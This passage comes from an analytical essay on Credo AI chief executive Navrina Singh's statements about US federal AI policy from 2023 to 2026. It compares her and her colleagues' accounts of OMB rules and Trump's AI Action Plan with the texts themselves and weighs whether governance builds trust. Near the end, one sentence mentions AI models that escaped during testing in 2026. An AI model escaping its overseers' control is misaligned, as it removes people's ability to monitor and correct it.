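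Singh does not seem to have commented publicly on either final memorandum, although she did talk about federal procurement in 2025. OMB's reply does not list the commenters, so it doesn't show whether Credo AI submitted a comment on the draft.

### A product for the deadline

Credo AI responded to M-24-10 on 9 May 2024, six weeks after OMB issued it, with a post on the company's website. *OMB Guidance* (Gamboa and Fuelle, 2024) explained the memorandum to federal agencies and announced a product to help them comply. Singh did not sign the post, but Lucía Gamboa had contributed to the November article.

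In their post, Gamboa and Fuelle gave the December deadline correctly but wrote that the requirements covered 24 agencies. Those were the large agencies that had to set up AI boards and publish AI strategies, while the minimum practices applied much more widely. Gamboa and Fuelle also wrote that agencies "will need" to obtain documents from vendors, such as descriptions of a model and its data, although the section they cited only recommended this. They did not discuss whether the rules were too strict or too weak.

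Credo AI launched the product with Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, at a technology exhibition that day. According to Gamboa and Fuelle, it would keep an inventory of an agency's AI systems, automate parts of the workflow and provide a library of risks and ways to control them. It would also help an agency assess vendors, monitor its compliance with the memorandum and organise human oversight of each use. The post told agencies that the deadlines were "fast approaching" and invited them to request a demonstration.

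In the hospital example, such software could store the impact assessment, remind staff about the yearly review and show the Chief AI Officer which steps were unfinished, which would be useful in a department with hundreds of systems. People would still have to decide whether finding 9 cancers justified 50 false alarms, and they could miss a poor test because all the forms were complete.

Credo AI had an especially direct commercial interest in these rules. OMB had told agencies to keep many new records or stop using their AI, and Singh's company was selling a way to keep them. Even in-house evaluation suited Credo AI, since agencies that check their own AI are likely customers for its software. Singh's approval of the draft is therefore weak evidence that the rules were good.

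Her interest is not evidence that the practices were bad, either. Friedler and Selbst trace them to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics and government that began well before Singh founded Credo AI. The Trump administration also kept many of them while trying to cut bureaucracy, and it had little reason to do so if they served only the companies selling compliance. And a hospital would have just as much reason to test a cancer detector on its own patients if nobody sold software for recording the results.

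## 2025 and 2026: Singh's comments after the order was revoked

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a new one, Executive Order 14179, three days later. He made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and gave White House staff 180 days to write a plan to achieve it. He also told them to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and identify any that hindered that goal, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. The stated reasons were that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and that American AI should be free from ideological bias.

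The White House published the resulting AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It recommends actions for agencies to speed up the development and use of AI, build data centres and power supplies, and export American technology. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in June 2026 he issued one on voluntary government access to frontier models (the most capable ones) before their release.

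Some people responded to the revocation at once. Alondra Nelson, a senior fellow at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, condemned it (*CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called it "a great move" in a post that The Washington Times (2025) quoted, because he thought most of AI's problems required faster innovation. Singh had praised the order in 2023 but does not seem to have published a response to its revocation, although she may have discussed it in an interview with Bloomberg the month it was revoked. Her first detailed comment on the new administration's policy appears to be an article from August.

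### Singh and Ray on the Action Plan

Two weeks after the White House released its AI Action Plan, Singh and her Credo AI colleague Akanksha Ray responded in *America's AI Action Plan* (Singh and Ray, 2025). They commended the White House for recognising that America would win the AI race "not just through raw computational power, but through trust".

Their argument starts from a passage in the plan where Trump's officials wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was now the reluctance of large organisations to use it, especially in fields like healthcare, rather than a shortage of models or tools. The officials listed distrust among the causes. Singh and Ray added that an organisation that can't trust its AI will keep it out of important decisions and never get beyond pilot projects. It would follow that a country will get more out of AI if its organisations have good reason to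 trust it, and Singh and Ray thought governance was the way to give them that reason.

They supported this with a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 32% of US adults trusted AI, compared with 50–77% in Asia-Pacific countries. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) confirms the American figure and puts China at 72%. It also reports that 54% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 19% embrace it, figures that Singh and Ray did not use.

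Singh and Ray were most specific about procurement. The administration proposed that the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, run a toolbox that would let any agency choose among several AI models. Singh and Ray called this "where trust will be tested". They warned that federal adoption would not scale in the long term unless contracts covered governance, including privacy, data security and transparency.

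In the veterans' hospital example, such a contract could require the vendor to supply what the hospital needs for OMB's checks and to warn staff before changing the model. Without those terms, the hospital might pay and then find that it can't complete the checks. This argument for contracts is stronger than the 2023 trickle-down argument because it depends on what agencies themselves need.

Singh and Ray also warned that Chief AI Officers might lack the budget and capacity to write full guidance for their agencies. They gave no figures, but Daniel Ho had raised a similar concern about Biden's order. The plan offers a talent exchange that would lend specialists to agencies that need them, though the lending agencies would then have fewer of their own. Singh and Ray also asked for continuity in the terms agencies use to classify AI risks. This may have been a polite objection to changing those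 terms, since OMB had just merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" into "high-impact".

### The article compared with the plan

Singh and Ray quoted the passage on slow adoption correctly. Elsewhere they made the plan sound firmer than it is.

| Singh and Ray's account | The plan |
|---|---|
| Agencies will coordinate "systematic AI testing" | Agencies should coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative" for academics |
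| "Federal requirements" for secure-by-design AI in safety-critical uses | Such uses "should" involve secure-by-design AI |
| Support for open models comes with "governance requirements" | The section on open models has no governance requirements |
| "A one-size-fits-all approach won't work for AI", given as a quotation | These words do not appear |
| The Chief AI Officer Council is "the primary venue for interagency coordination" | The same words, followed by "and collaboration on AI adoption" |

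The hackathon is the least serious of these errors, because the plan includes substantial work on evaluation. NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies run their own tests. The AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The invented quotation also has some basis, since the administration proposed separate standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture.

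The word "requirements" is a bigger problem, because a company can ignore a recommendation. The administration let developers decide whether to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, and mostly proposed ways to increase their use. The shortened quotation about the council also changes the council's purpose. Singh and Ray described Chief AI Officers as the government's risk managers. OMB's rules do make the officers responsible for managing risk, but the plan assigns their council to promote adoption.

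Singh and Ray wrote that the White House had embedded trust requirements throughout the plan. But outside the footnotes, the word "trustworthy" appears only once, in a paragraph about keeping AI free of ideological bias. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the same connection when he presented the plan. He said systems had to "reflect truth and objectivity" for all Americans to adopt AI, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). The administration wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems met that standard, and Trump signed an order to this effect the same day, according to CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*.

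Singh and Ray used "trust" to mean that an organisation knows what AI it has, has tested it and can control it. A chatbot could satisfy the administration on ideology without meeting that standard, for example if nobody had measured how often it gives veterans wrong advice about their benefits.

Singh and Ray told customers that the plan called for a revision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Singh's advisory committee had wanted agencies to adopt widely, and that Credo AI could help them keep up. Their most important omission was that the revision was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company could still test its hiring software for discrimination without those references, but it would have less reason to think it should.

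Singh and Ray were also "heartened" to see Credo AI's recommendations reflected in the plan. NITRD, the government's research coordination office, hosts a page with 10,068 public submissions. Many probably asked for better standards and evaluations, so it is hard to tell whose advice influenced the plan.

### The Axios interview

Singh was blunter at an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race* paraphrases her as warning that America would lose to China unless the industry adopted tougher safety standards. It quotes her as saying that if a conversation about AI innovation leaves out governance and trust, "we should really count ourselves out".

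She called the Action Plan a good start but said the industry needed to invest more in risk assessment. This was a criticism of companies more than of the administration, which was preparing to ask businesses to help cut red tape.

Singh also argued that stronger governance, by which she meant a company managing AI risks under its own policies, is not the same as more regulation. The two do differ, since a bank can test its lending model every month even if no law requires it. But holding a company to its own policies protects other people only if the policies are good. If the bank's policy allows it to wrongly refuse twice as many women as men, it can follow that policy perfectly and still treat women badly.

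Governance and regulation also overlap more than the argument implies. OMB's rules were regulation of a sort, and they required agencies to practice governance. Such a rule matters for agencies that would not have done this otherwise, and the rest lose little from it.

### State laws and exports

In 2025, Congress twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year override of state AI laws from a large budget bill, and Congress later left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). With his December order, Trump tried to partly achieve the same result without Congress.

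The order did not cancel any state law. It set up other ways to pressure states, including lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). In January 2026, the attorney general created a task force to bring the lawsuits, but it had not filed any by March. Kennedys' *A short primer to President Trump’s Executive Order* reports that Trump singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could push models to produce "false results" to avoid treating groups differently. He exempted some state laws, including those on child safety.

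Credo AI responded on 16 December with *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort to Advance a National AI* (2025), a statement issued under the company's name rather than Singh's. The statement neither supports nor opposes overriding state laws. In it, the company advises businesses to keep investing in governance that works across state, federal and international rules, and offers to help the administration and Congress design a national framework. The statement does not mention Colorado or discrimination.

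This was sensible advice for customers, because the state laws remained in force and nobody knew how the lawsuits would go, but it added almost nothing to the policy debate. It is unclear which approach would benefit the company more, since a patchwork of state laws creates demand for help with compliance, but a national framework based on testing and documentation could create more.

In *4 Trust-Building Strategies That Will Determine America's AI Export Success*, published six days later, Ray (2025) took a clearer position on the administration's programme for exporting American AI, which supports groups of companies that sell hardware, models and applications together. Ray wanted the government to count governance tools as part of the package and to score the groups' proposals partly on governance. She also asked for federal help with outside assessments and for more investment in NIST,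 CAISI and international standards bodies. Singh did not sign this article, so it is only indirect evidence of her views.

Ray's reason was that American companies were losing contracts abroad when they couldn't show that their systems were trustworthy. She named no companies and gave no numbers, but the pattern is believable. She also wrote that European buyers look for risk management in line with the EU AI Act. This suggests that at least some of the demand for governance comes from regulation, which fits awkwardly with Singh's separation of the two.

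In 2026 Singh seems to have made no public comment on the June order, and her company, Credo AI, focused on businesses. Its *The AI Trust Summit 2026* (2026) advertised an October event in New York about governing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The announcement describes this as a problem for the companies that use agents, not a research problem. But it is also a research problem, given the models that escaped during testing that year.

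### A change of emphasis or a change of position

In both of her long articles on federal policy, from November 2023 and August 2025, Singh wanted better evaluations, agreed standards and government purchasing that rewards careful suppliers. Both times she also thought that well-designed oversight could leave room for innovation.

Singh and Ray made a different case for the new administration, writing about competitive advantage and American leadership. They did not mention discrimination, bias or civil rights, even when discussing healthcare and finance. They also left out Biden's order and its revocation, though they praised a plan whose introduction calls the previous administration's actions "dangerous" and whose first section says the order foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime".

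Singh may have been saying the same things in language that Trump's officials would listen to. Her requests overlapped with her earlier ones and she never disowned the order, which supports this reading. Rights weren't prominent in her 2023 article with Fuelle either, which left out OMB's six extra practices for AI that affected rights. The change of co-author might explain some of the difference in tone. And an article attacking the administration for revoking the order would probably have had little influence on how officials carried out the plan.

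The other reading is that her position changed. In 2023 she and Fuelle expected federal standards to "force change" across private industry, and they saw this as a strength of the order. By 2025 she and Ray praised standards as "enablers, not barriers", and she told Axios that governance did not mean more regulation. She had also become less critical. Fuelle and Singh had warned a friendly administration about regulatory capture and the weaknesses of its compute threshold. Singh and Ray reviewed a plan that conflicted more with her earlier views, but they treated it more gently and did not repeat the warning about capture.

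The first reading better fits what she asked for. But a change of emphasis this large still matters, because officials who read only the 2025 article would not learn that Singh had ever valued the order or that anything was lost when it was revoked. She doesn't appear to have commented on the Colorado law or the changes to NIST's framework. A comment on either would have helped show which reading is right, because she would have had to choose between the administration's policy and protections against discrimination.

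### Does trust drive adoption?

Singh's central claim in 2025 was that better governance produces trust, which leads to adoption. In the hospital example, many doctors will start to ignore the cancer system if most of its warnings are false. Testing the system before purchase could reveal the problem. If the vendor then fixed it, doctors would have better reason to use the system.

The survey is weaker evidence because it shows that Americans distrust AI, but not that distrust keeps organisations from using it. Not using AI may also contribute to distrust. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2025) reports that trust is 37 points higher in the US when generative AI helps people understand complex ideas, and Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* suggests that good experiences at work can greatly increase trust. However, people who already trust AI may use it more and so have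 more good experiences. Still, if use creates trust, the administration's plan for a "try-first" culture could raise trust without much new governance, at least where the tools work well.

Much of the distrust also has causes that a company's governance programme can't address. Edelman found that people with a strong sense of grievance against government, business and the wealthy were 22 points less trusting of AI. Among employees who thought AI was making their jobs more secure, 50% embraced it, compared with 21% of those who thought the opposite. In *The AI Trust Imperative*, Westcott, Edelman's head of technology, attributed the gap between China and the US partly to how societies perceive risk, control and opportunity, and not just to policy. Better risk assessments in American companies might therefore do little to close the gap.

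Some people think rules slow adoption. The passage Singh and Ray quoted lists "a complex regulatory landscape" alongside distrust, though they based their argument on distrust. Biden's order is a poor example of rules slowing adoption, because it bound few private companies. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, responded to the revocation by saying there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back. That is not enough to defend all rules, since the fifteen practices in M-24-10 would certainly have taken a hospital time and money. Neither side offered measurements of whether those practices delayed useful systems more often than they stopped bad ones.

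Critics who want enforceable rights raise the objection I find hardest for Singh to answer. If an AI system wrongly denies a veteran benefits, the veteran needs to know about the decision and be able to appeal it. The Department of Veterans Affairs has little commercial reason to offer this, because the veteran can't get those benefits elsewhere. A private lender has more reason to care about its reputation, but applicants can't complain about the reason for a refusal if they never learn it. Voluntary governance could include notice and appeals, and a conscientious company would provide them, but the person affected couldn't insist on them.

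Singh's argument from adoption also justifies governance as a way to increase the use of AI, whereas OMB's minimum practices existed partly to prevent its use. If a hospital's cancer detector has a serious bias that no one can fix, the hospital should stop using it. Singh could reply that scandals damage trust in the long run, but that gives the hospital a reason to stop only if somebody is likely to find out about the bias.
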